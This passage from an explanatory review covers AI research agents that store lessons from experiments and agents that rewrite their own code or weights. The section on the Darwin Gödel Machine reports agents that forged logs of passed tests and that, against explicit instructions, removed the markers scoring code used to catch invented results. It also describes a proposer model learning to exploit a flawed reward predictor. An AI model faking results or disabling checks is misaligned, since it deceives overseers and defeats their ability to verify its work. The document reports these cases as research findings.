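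Bisht and colleagues expect the objection that larger models and better harnesses will solve these problems. They reply that more published successes cannot teach what failed experiments would, and they cite the 1.5 per cent figure from Ríos-García and colleagues as evidence against relying on harnesses. Kevin Jablonka and N. M. Anoop Krishnan co-wrote both papers, so the Ríos-García paper is not independent support. Bisht and colleagues also answer the objection that human scientists are biased too, arguing that replication and criticism correct individual scientists, while a second AI model is likely to share the first one's bias.

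The best answer to them is that an agent in a discovery loop can run an experiment and record the failure, so it is not limited to published papers or the opinions of other models. Bisht and colleagues claim that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the computational models behind their predictions. Yet Coutant and colleagues used Eve to revise its yeast model this way in 2019, although without language models. One of the paper's main recommendations is a lasting record of beliefs that changes with evidence. A harness can provide one, and EpiCompass and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol do so in part.

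This answer is strong on failed experiments, and one of the paper's examples supports it. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on records that included unpublished failed syntheses. The model predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. But the answer does not address choosing problems, which people still largely do, or practical skills that nobody has written down.

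## Trials of agents that reuse what earlier runs taught

Papers leave out much of the practical skill of laboratory work, but an agent that does the work can write down what it learns. In the trials described here, the language model's weights stay fixed while the agent's store of facts, procedures and tools grows. An experimenter can measure how much the stored experience helps by repeating a task with an empty store.

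### From a finished run to a stored lesson

Suppose the enzyme agent has heated a plate to 58 °C, and the wells at the edge have lost water and given false readings. To benefit from this later, the agent has to do six things:

1. It records the run, including its commands, the raw readings and any errors.
2. It judges the run with a verifier. Control wells that hold the same mixture should agree, for example, and here the ones at the edge do not.
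3. It extracts a lesson, such as "leave the edge wells empty."
4. It stores the lesson with a link to the run and the conditions under which the lesson applies, such as heating above 50 °C for at least ten minutes.
5. It retrieves the lesson when a new task meets those conditions.
6. It narrows or withdraws the lesson if it stops being useful, for example because the laboratory has bought plates with tight lids.

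Extracting the lesson is the least certain step. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that labeling a whole run a "success" or "failure" does not show which of its actions caused the outcome. Any lesson is therefore partly a guess. The enzyme agent, for example, might have blamed the heating block instead.

### LabApprentice: checking each step with an instrument

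*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork by checking each step of an experiment as well as its result. The University of Notre Dame team, a different group from the one that built OPERA, gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a robot arm, cameras, a balance, a stirring hot plate and a potentiostat, which measures electrical properties. The hot plate has no API, so the arm turns its knobs and a camera reads its display.

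After each step, the agent has to write down what it believes happened before it reads the instrument. For example, it might write that it poured 20 grams, then read the balance and record whether it was right. This order keeps the agent from fitting its account to the reading. Step-by-step checks matter most in long procedures, where even rare failures add up.

Every run starts a new session with no memory except the store, which holds notes, written instructions, programs and the positions of objects on the bench. Before finishing, the agent saves whatever the next run should reuse. In one task, it had to pour equal amounts of water into two dishes, each to within half a gram, and none of its first three runs got both dishes right. In the third run, it measured about 0.8 grams of water arriving after the command to stop, so it stored a rule to stop pouring that far short of the target.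 The next two runs filled each dish correctly in a single pour, and the second of them raised the margin to 1.2 grams.

The researchers repeated four tasks with new targets or positions. They then reran the second version of each task with an empty store. The table gives the agent's and the arm's working time in minutes, excluding both fixed waits, such as heating, and time spent waiting for the operator.

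| Task | First run | Second run | Last run | Second version, empty store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a set weight of water | 21.4 | 10.3 | 8.7 (third) | 23.2 |
| Heat and reweigh a beaker | 25.1 | 19.6 | 19.6 (second) | 25.4 |
| Split water between two dishes | 48.4 | 48.2 | 22.3 (fifth) | 78.8 |
| Calibrate two conductivity cells | 20.2 | 14.7 | 15.5 (third) | Stopped at 34.1 |

Working time fell by 22 to 59 per cent from the first run to the last, and at least 84 per cent of each saving came from less time spent reasoning and programming. The pouring run with an empty store took about as long as the first run, so the later versions of the task were probably not just easier. Success improved only in the splitting task, where the agent met two of three criteria in its first run and all three in its fifth. With an empty store it met one. The operator stopped the empty-store calibration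 run after the agent cracked a cell.

These comparisons mostly measure practice at a familiar task. The agent's first attempt at a task, when it already has tools from earlier tasks, is a better indication of transfer. Its first splitting run used the pouring and balance programs and took 48.4 minutes, versus 78.8 for the run with an empty store. But its first heating run also had the pouring tools and took 25.1 minutes, almost exactly as long as the heating run without them. Targets and positions differed slightly in both comparisons, so the results are only suggestive.

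The agent also used stored programs to build new ones. Its program for handling dishes imports code from a route planner that it wrote for the pouring task. For the calibration task, the agent read the potentiostat's help files and wrote a program to run the instrument, taking 14.5 minutes to get a first measurement. Later runs reused the program and got their first measurements in 6.4 and 8.0 minutes.

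The fifth task combined these skills in a four-hour procedure to make a conductive hydrogel, and the agent used 13 of its 14 stored programs. It mixed the ingredients, filled two molds, heated them for two hours and measured the gels, meeting all eight criteria. The gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, compared with 0.71 for one the researchers made by hand. This shows that the programs work together. But the researchers did not repeat the task with an empty store because of the cost of materials, so nobody knows how much the stored programs helped.

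The other results are also preliminary. Xu and colleagues ran each condition once, on one bench, and did the runs with an empty store last. They also corrected some of the agent's notes between runs, though never its programs, so these corrections may account for part of the improvement.

### What "55 to 63 per cent of operations" means

Xu and colleagues estimate that the types of operation in their five tasks account for 63 per cent of the operations in a collection of biochemistry protocols (2,481 of 3,915), 61 per cent in a collection of inorganic syntheses (3,364 of 5,547) and 55 per cent in a collection of organic syntheses (514 of 939).

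An operation counts as covered if any of the five tasks includes an operation of the same type. For example, all 1,301 transfers in the biochemistry protocols count because the robot poured liquids. But the robot had a tolerance of half a gram, or about 500 microlitres of water, while a biochemist may need to transfer five microlitres. The robot never attempted the protocols in these collections, so the percentages are not success rates.

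A protocol also fails if a single necessary step is impossible. If each step had an independent 60 per cent chance of being covered, only about 8 per cent of five-step protocols would be fully covered (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). The types of operation not covered include common ones such as centrifuging, washing and purification.

### LabEvolver: learning how much acid to add

LabApprentice's agent writes its own programs, whereas the robot in *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) learns to make better use of actions designed by people. It works in two loops. In the inner loop, software turns camera images and instrument readings into a description of the bench, which lists each object, its position and properties such as the pH of a beaker's contents. The agent chooses an action, and a safety gate checks that the command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment and is physically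 possible. For example, the gate blocks the agent from picking up the pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube. After each action, the software updates the description.

The outer loop starts when a trial ends. A language model extracts lessons about skills, strategy and safety, and stores each with the state in which it was useful. One strategy lesson is that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement if the target is pH 5. Each lesson has a priority score that rises or falls as new trials support or contradict it. The score also decays if successful trials do not use the lesson, and the software deletes any lesson whose score falls below zero.

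To test the outer loop, the researchers had the robot bring a solution to pH 5 with and without stored experience. All six attempts succeeded.

| Language model | Additions, without → with | Blocked actions, without → with | Minutes, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 14.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 → 2 | 15 → 2 | 38.5 → 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 22.0 → 19.1 |

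Experience helped all three models, but Qwen accounts for about four fifths of the time saved. One slow attempt can greatly affect an average of three.

A harder task tests transfer better. The robot had to reach a target pH and a target electrical conductivity at once, although each reagent can change both. It needed 21 additions without experience, but only 11 with experience from other targets only, which also cut the time by 55 per cent. Experience from pouring and pH adjustment alone also reduced the number of operations. This is evidence of a small capability gain on a closely related task, though it concerns only one target.

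The robot also learned to pour more accurately. After 40 practice trials with 20 grams of water, its average error was 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 grams for a hand-tuned controller. It later poured water, sugar solution and olive oil in amounts from 10 to 40 grams, and 41 of 43 test pours came within 0.2 grams of the target. But it adapted its settings to each liquid and amount, and the results include no comparison with a robot that started without the water trials.

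Wang and colleagues tested the outer loop on a larger scale in ALFWorld, the simulated household. LabEvolver finished 91.4 per cent of 500 tasks within 20 steps, compared with 76.2 per cent for a ReAct agent without memory. MemP, an earlier method that stores a procedure from every run, reached 87.6 per cent, so having a memory seems to matter more than its exact design. However, LabEvolver ended with only 281 stored entries, compared with MemP's 1,177.

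### ExpEvolve: learning which ideas raise a score

Computational searches can try many more candidates than a robot can. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which a language model writes programs to solve a mathematical problem and an evaluator scores each one. Earlier systems show the model some previous programs and ask for a better one, which often leads it to adjust small details. ExpEvolve instead looks for ideas that quite different programs share, such as a way of starting the search or refining its result.

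A simplified calculation shows why this could help. Suppose there are K possible programs whose scores have nothing in common. Finding a good one then takes a number of evaluations proportional to K. But if d known features determine the score, and each adds a fixed amount, the number grows only with

d × log K.

For example, twenty yes-or-no ideas allow about a million combinations, but d × log K is less than 300. Both formulas leave out factors for noise and the required precision. But nobody gives the agent the right list of ideas.

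To build the list, ExpEvolve looks for pairs of programs with very different scores that its current ideas do not explain. A language model suggests what might explain the difference, and ExpEvolve checks the suggestion against every program tried so far. It then asks for new programs with a promising idea added or removed, and compares their scores with those of programs written in the same round without such guidance. If the best score stops improving, ExpEvolve steers the search away from the ideas that the top programs share. The search needs this variety because if two ideas always occur together, ExpEvolve cannot tell from the scores which one matters. Likewise, the enzyme agent could not tell whether calcium had helped if it always added salt too.

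Chen and colleagues compared ExpEvolve with SCS, a simpler search, on 11 mathematical problems with 200 programs per run. With 20 rounds of ten programs, ExpEvolve had the better average on ten problems and tied on the other. With ten rounds of twenty, it did better on eight and tied on three. Each average comes from only three runs. In one run that the researchers examined closely, ExpEvolve's ideas guided 92 of the 200 programs. Those 92 produced 6 of the 11 new best scores, only slightly more than their share of the programs.

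SCS also shows the language model earlier programs, so this comparison is between two ways of using experience. A further test made the comparison fairer by giving both methods the same history. On six machine-learning tasks, an existing search system continued from 20 earlier steps with and without ExpEvolve, and on all six it did better on average with ExpEvolve. But ExpEvolve learns its ideas afresh for each problem. The researchers report that its advantages "transfer" to other language models and kinds of task, meaning that the method works there too. They did not test whether ideas learned on one problem help with another.

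### Lessons from one research task to another

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests this kind of transfer in a series of computational research tasks on energy systems. Before each task, a fresh agent received lessons from the earlier tasks, shuffled lessons as a control, or none. Relevant lessons changed where the agents started and how efficiently they searched, but did not reliably improve their final results. Some very specific lessons kept an agent using a weaker type of model.

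*RecurSciBench* (2026) also finds uneven transfer between scientific tasks. An agent could improve overall and still get worse at individual tasks. One system did worse overall whichever of six sets of earlier tasks it had learned from. Another system had learned to choose the simplest of several nearly equal solutions. On a new task, this rule led it to drop variables that the analysis needed.

Studies report opposite effects from skills that agents write for themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), such skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while skills curated by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent's own skills raised its success from 47.0 to 53.4 per cent. That agent wrote each skill after attempting a task and then repeated the same task, so the gain shows the value of practice rather than transfer to other tasks. The experiments in *LegoSR* (2026),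 a system that discovers equations from data, are stricter because each task can use lessons only from other families of equations.

### How stored errors spread

An agent that reasons from its own records can be wrong much more often than the records are. Suppose each stored result is sound with probability 0.95 and errors are independent. The chance that all ten results behind a conclusion are sound is

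0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A conclusion based on ten results may still be true if one of them is false, but the agent no longer has good grounds for it. The agent might store that conclusion as a fact and later combine it with nine others, each based on ten different results. If each result independently has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

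Real errors are often not independent. If all ten results came from one balance, they might be all sound or all wrong, and the chance that all are sound could stay near 95 per cent. But the wrong results would agree with each other, so the agent would have no reason to doubt them. A-Lab's misidentified materials carry a similar risk.

Errors can also return after the agent deletes them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a false rule leads an agent to act wrongly, and the agent later derives the same rule from the record of those actions. They found that rules were more often associated with failure if they came from runs influenced by other rules associated with failure. This fits the proposed cycle but does not prove it, because difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. In a controlled test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded on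 23 per cent without skills, 40 per cent with correct skills and 20 per cent with deliberately false ones, so it completed only about one fewer task with false skills than with none.

Lessons drawn from correct solutions can become misleading if a language model keeps rewriting them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve without help. It still solved every puzzle after summarizing all the solutions at once, but when it went through the set repeatedly and updated its summary after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 53 per cent by the tenth round. In rewriting the summary, the model had merged different kinds of puzzle and left out when each lesson applied.

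Other lessons become false because the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience was out of date. These agents succeeded 46 per cent of the time after one earlier task, 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten, apparently because they trusted a familiar method more. Agents with valid experience succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

### Tracing, retesting and keeping failures

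One remedy is to store a record of where each lesson came from. Lee and colleagues' WikiTrace system links every lesson to a diagnosis of the original run and to the run's full record. The agent is instructed to open these if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. On new tasks in simulated worlds and everyday software, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. This meets the main requirement for showing a capability gain, although the new tasks were similar to the old ones and few resembled research.

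The links also reduced failures on tasks that the agent normally solved without memory, from 6.5 per cent with lessons alone to 4.5 per cent with the links. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since an agent without memory failed 9.7 per cent of the same tasks when it tried them again.

WikiTrace keeps failed runs as well as successful ones. On two sets of tasks, lessons from failures alone helped more than lessons from successes alone, and using both worked best. But lessons from failures are also riskier because the agent may misidentify why a run failed. On one set, an agent with only lessons from failures failed 9.3 per cent of the tasks it normally solved, or 7.1 per cent if it could check the original runs.

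Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a more drastic remedy, an agent that keeps the records of its runs, writes new guidance for each task when needed, and discards it afterwards. Averaged over three language models and three sets of new tasks, it succeeded 59.9 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for an agent that stored its lessons and 53.5 per cent for one that only reread old runs. A false rule can still influence the records, but the agent never retrieves the rule itself. WikiTrace's results suggest that an agent need not always discard its lessons, at least if it can trace them and never rewrites them. Checking lessons before storing them can also help. When GPT-5.5 screened new skills for an online shopping task, the success rate rose from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent.

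A record of scientific findings also has to show how certain each finding is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, warns that a finding can lose its caveats when an agent condenses its notes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing the claim, the evidence and the result of each check separately, so that a later check can replace an earlier result without erasing the evidence. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), such safeguards are not yet standard in autonomous research.

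Provenance cannot reveal an error that is already in the raw data, such as a reading from a badly calibrated balance. Finding such an error takes a new measurement, preferably with a different instrument. In the example with ten stored results, suppose that retesting catches 80 per cent of the false ones and never rejects a sound one. The chance that a surviving result is sound rises from 95 to about 99 per cent, and the chance that ten surviving results are all sound rises from 60 to about 90 per cent.

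Retesting every stored result would use up the time the store was meant to save, so an agent should first retest the results that support the most conclusions. Links between records make these easy to find. For example, if forty conclusions depend on one calibration of the plate reader, the agent should repeat that calibration before checking a result it has used only once.

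## Experiments that change the agent's code or weights

A change to the agent's code or model weights affects every later task without any retrieval, unlike a stored lesson. It can also make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well, so experimenters have to retest the whole agent after each change. The best-documented experiments of this kind use problems that a computer can score.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

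In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for practical agents, because a new testing tool, for example, may help with one language model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. (This is a different group from Zhang, Lin and colleagues in the previous section.)

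Their system starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model's weights never change, but the agent can edit the Python code that makes up the rest of it. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores and few existing offspring both raise an agent's chance, which never falls to zero.
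2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last rule proved useful, since the best agent of the main run had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

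After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The winning agent had scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents during the search. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the winning agent's higher score on the 50 tasks probably reflects luck or a good fit to those tasks.

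The agents had learned to view files by line, to replace exact pieces of text instead of whole files, and to take earlier attempts into account. They also generated several solutions to each task and had a second model pick the best one. This takes more compute, which may account for part of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the best agents under new conditions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

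| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The tests that swapped benchmarks come close to the comparison that would show a capability gain, because the search had never used the new tasks. An agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, but one evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

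To test whether these features would have turned up in any long search, even if the agents doing the editing hadn't improved, the researchers had the original agent write all the changes. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that better agents make better edits. Without the archive, one bad edit made further progress harder.

Even so, the agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. The design also assumes that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will be good at improving itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine relaxes this assumption by guiding its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. There may be less to gain from editing a harness today, because newer models' scores seem to depend less on it.

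### When the agent games the test

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of a system it built with a Canadian university group, reports that some agents cheated. An agent would write a log showing that it had run and passed software tests when it had run none. It later took this log as genuine and concluded that its changes worked.

The developers then asked the system to fix the problem and rewarded agents for not inventing tool results. Many agents found real solutions. Others, against explicit instructions, removed the markers that the scoring code used to detect invented results, and one of these agents got a perfect score. The developers discovered the removals because the archive keeps every edit.

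OPERA measured the risk of false gains in optical experiments. This risk is greater when an agent edits code, because the agent may be able to change the evidence that the verifier checks. Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach prevents direct tampering, but it does not prevent solutions that exploit a flawed score.

### Organon: an agent that revises its own search

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its agents between rounds of testing. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites itself while still working on a problem. Organon starts with a program and has up to 100 attempts to find a higher-scoring one. It assigns each attempt to a worker, a language model that edits one candidate program.

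Organon can edit almost everything about how it works: the rules for picking, varying and keeping candidates, its extra tests, tools and memory, its instructions to workers, and its control loop. It cannot edit the official scoring program, the starting program or the limit on attempts.

The agent decides how many attempts to make before its next review, and its code stays fixed until then. At the review, it looks at the scores, the ancestry of the candidates and any error reports, then chooses whether to continue, revise itself or stop. A revision takes effect before the next attempt without having to pass a separate test, and the agent keeps all its candidates and records. The agent judges from later results whether to keep the revision, and it withdrew some of its changes on 12 of 21 problems.

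In one programming contest problem, Organon detected that one of its rules was keeping the five weakest candidates instead of the strongest. It corrected the rule and restored a discarded program, and the final winner was derived from that program. In another problem, which involved packing 26 circles into a square, it had made no progress for 17 attempts because its programs could not reliably reproduce their best arrangement. It began saving the arrangement as numbers, and the score rose again.

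Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with three other search systems, using the same language model and the same limit of 100 attempts.

| Type of problem | Number | Organon's result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design | 10 | Best on all ten, with a mean score 20.5% above the next system's |
| Code for graphics processors | 4 | Best on three |
| Mathematical constructions | 3 | Best on one, third on one and last on one |
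| Computer systems | 4 | Best on three, two of them by less than 0.2%, and tied on one |

The algorithm design result is convincing as a comparison of systems because the scores come from test cases the search never used. But giving each system the same number of attempts does not equalize compute, since Organon also uses compute to study its history and rewrite itself.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the self-revision contributed. On 14 of the 21 problems, at least 70 per cent of the improvement came after the first revision. But Organon typically made that revision after only four attempts, so most of the improvement would have come later even if the revisions had been useless. A fair test would run the same agent several times per problem with revision switched off. Ahmed and colleagues leave such tests to future work, along with carrying revisions from one problem to the next.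 Organon therefore shows that an agent can change its research methods during a task, but not that it starts the next task as a better researcher.

### ASI-Evolve: experiments that train a model

Experiments that train a neural network take more compute. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs such experiments on model designs, training data and training algorithms. (This group is separate from the Xu groups behind OPERA and LabApprentice.) In each round, the system retrieves notes from published papers and its own past attempts, writes a new program and runs it. It then condenses the logs into a short report for later rounds.

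The task was to redesign the attention operation in language models, which normally compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. The system looked for designs that need less computation than standard attention and beat DeltaNet, an existing human design. It tested ideas on models with about 20 million weights and retested the promising ones at 340 million. Over 1,773 rounds, 105 designs beat DeltaNet in the second test. The researchers then trained versions of five of them with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

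The best of the five averaged 52.01 across 16 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, both human designs. Almost all of its lead over DeltaNet came from the ten benchmarks that had guided the search, where it led by 1.52 points, compared with only 0.25 on the six new ones. Another of the five led DeltaNet by 0.66 points on the new benchmarks.

The training algorithms produced larger differences. The starting point was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned high rewards. After 300 rounds, three of the new algorithms were significantly better than GRPO at training a model with 14 billion weights. The best raised the score on one mathematics contest from 67.5 to 80.0 per cent, and on another from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent.

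The loop for improving training data mostly avoided training runs. The system wrote rules for cleaning web text, and a language model scored samples of the cleaned documents. The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on the full collections only afterwards. The average score across 18 benchmarks was 40.2 with the original text and 44.1 with the cleaned text. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 27.5 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 46.1 per cent.

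Xu and colleagues describe this work as a closed loop for AI self-improvement. The system discovered better ways to build models, but the models it trained were not used to design the next ones, so the evidence that it improved its products is clearer than the evidence that it improved itself. The records weakly suggest that the system learned from its own experience, to which the researchers traced 38.2 per cent of all the designs and 44.8 per cent of the 105 successful ones. But the system had more experience to draw on for later designs, which may have been better for other reasons.

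### Training on predicted results

To change the agent's own weights, one could reward its language model for each proposal that turns out well. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculate what this would cost if the proposals concern how to train other language models. One test, training a model with 486 million weights, takes about 45 hours on a modern graphics processor. A modest course of reinforcement learning needs 100 updates, each based on 32 research situations with eight proposals apiece:

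100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals, and 25,600 × 45 ≈ 1.15 million processor-hours.

This would cost more than 16 million dollars. The researchers' method, LM2LM, therefore uses a "research world model", a second language model with fixed weights. It reads the records of 100 real training runs and predicts how much each new proposal would help. This predicted gain is the main part of the reward. The method also limits the influence of extreme predictions, penalizes proposals that are unworkable or repeat earlier ones, and gives a small bonus for unusual ideas.

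The danger is that the proposing model learns to please the predictor. Averaged over its proposals,

real gain = predicted gain + (real gain − predicted gain),

and training raises only the first term on the right. Suppose that eight proposals are all worthless, and that the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of one unit. The best-looking of the eight will then appear to be worth about 1.4 units. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever made that proposal look good, and the next batch contains more of the same.

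This happened when the researchers never updated the predictor's records. The predictor estimated that one change to the way a small model called NanoChat is trained would bring a benefit of 0.7 to 1.25 units, but the change caused a loss of 1.46. By step 64 of training, the share of NanoChat proposals containing that change had grown from 30 to 79 per cent. The predictor could tell which of two proposals was better 72 per cent of the time early on, but only 37 per cent of the time by step 128, which is worse than chance.

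Lin and colleagues limit the problem by pausing training three times to run the proposals that the predictor rates most highly and add the real results to the records it reads. After the first pause, the share of NanoChat proposals with the overrated change fell to 8 per cent, and the predictor still ranked pairs correctly 61 per cent of the time at step 128. With 200 real runs in total, the average gain was 17.1 when the extra runs tested the proposer's top-rated ideas and 10.8 when they tested a random sample.

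To judge the final proposer, the researchers actually ran its proposals on ten development tasks it had not trained on. The table covers the tasks that involve ordinary left-to-right language models. The gain is the reduction in prediction error on unseen text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse | Cases in which LM2LM did better |
|---|---|---|---|
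| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | −7.9 | 70.4% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reading 300 real results | 4.0 | 40.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained to imitate 300 tested proposals | −12.2 | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6-sol, reading 300 real results | 6.2 | 29.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39.2% | |

This is good evidence that changing the weights made the agent more capable. The trained and untrained copies faced the same new tasks, and real experiments determined their scores. The gain also held on a family of models that the researchers had left out of training. Some of the trained copy's skill may have come from the predictor, which was GPT-6-sol, but its average score was much higher than GPT-6-sol's. It beat the version of GPT-6-sol that read 300 results in only about half the cases, so its higher average must come from larger gains in the cases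 it won.

The skill is also narrow. The trained model suggests single changes, and Lin and colleagues did not test it on complete research projects. They also did not use the improved models to suggest further changes, so the experiment covers one round of improvement.

### What is known about training on physical results

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that models trained on human text can't go far beyond what people already know, and that agents should instead learn from long streams of their own actions and the consequences. In their view, rewards should come from the world, such as the measured strength of a material, rather than from a person's opinion of a proposal. They note that a model trained only on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and that only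 contact with reality would correct it. They also expect the need for physical experience to slow self-improvement, because physical actions take time to produce results.

Some companies are built around similar ideas. In 2025, Periodic Labs announced that it would build AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to learn from, and Lila Sciences described a plan for AI-run laboratories that would lead to "scientific superintelligence." These announcements describe plans and do not report measured capability gains.

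*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from physical trials. Most of these robots handle objects, and some have learned to grasp from tens of thousands of real attempts. Newer systems also learn from mistakes and human corrections during use. Physical results can therefore improve a network's weights, but adding data that robots collect on their own often brings only modest gains, which level off and sometimes reverse.

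Luo and colleagues identify four conditions for a gain to carry forward, and each could fail for the enzyme agent if its owners retrained it on its own plates:

- The new results must address what the agent still lacks. Another hundred plates of amylase may teach it nothing about lipases.
- The part of the agent that receives the lesson must be able to use it. A better prediction of how fast wells dry out is no help if the agent cannot choose which wells to fill.
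- The lesson must survive changes in tasks and equipment. Training on readings from one plate reader may mislead the agent when the laboratory buys another.
- Further practice must remain safe and affordable.

Physical verifiers are also less reliable than software tests. If a plate's edge wells give low readings and nobody notices, training will build the error into the weights. The laboratory can restore an earlier copy of the model, but it can't recover the reagents it used or undo damage to the equipment.

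The number of trials is another obstacle. One separation in the Toronto dye study took seven minutes, and at that rate 25,600 experiments would keep one instrument running continuously for four months. A laboratory might therefore use a predictor and check it with real experiments, as Lin and colleagues did. They also found that training the model to imitate tested proposals made it worse, even when they kept only the successful ones, while letting it read the same results helped. Other laboratories with only a few hundred experiments to learn from may face the same problem.

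According to Luo and colleagues, physical studies have shown better behavior, faster later learning and improvements to the learning procedure itself. They have not yet isolated a gain from recursion, in which what the system learns from one revision makes its next revision better. Luo and colleagues propose testing for this with two rounds of revision. For example, the enzyme agent could revise its training method after each of two campaigns, and researchers could compare its second revision with that of a copy that had no access to what was learned from the first revision.

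### Why a better programmer may not be a better chemist

The time saved in the LabApprentice trials suggests that better programming would help a laboratory agent with much of its work. An agent that writes drivers and analysis scripts without errors will also produce fewer false readings.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements work because software tests quickly show whether an edit was right. But a better way to replace lines in a file does not help an agent decide whether calcium or acidity explains why an enzyme is inactive. Programming experience can even suggest the wrong explanation, as when Claude mistook foaming samples for software bugs.

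A search method can also be useful in another field without making the agent an expert there. Xu and colleagues used ASI-Evolve to design a model that predicts which drugs bind to which proteins. The model improved a standard measure of accuracy by 6.94 points in tests on unfamiliar cases. The system could do this because it had a dataset and an automatic score, whereas a chemist often has to work out what to measure first.

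### Why gains may compound or level off

Suppose that an agent's first revision improves its performance by 10 points, and that each revision brings r times the gain of the one before. After many revisions the total approaches

10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r), if r is below 1.

With r = 0.5, the agent never gains more than 20 points in total. With r = 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the tenth revision adds nearly 24 points. A better agent may find better revisions, which raises r, but it also uses up the easy ones first, which lowers r. Experiments that don't get faster also lower r.

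The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor levelled off sooner than the version that edited itself. This suggests that self-improvement raised r, but not that r exceeded 1. A percentage score is a poor test of compounding because it can't rise above 100.

Researchers can also look for compounding at AI companies, whose products help with their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal test results, computing use, staffing and surveys.

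The team found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. This is roughly what one would expect, since 80 per cent of the extra speed gives 1.8, and 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

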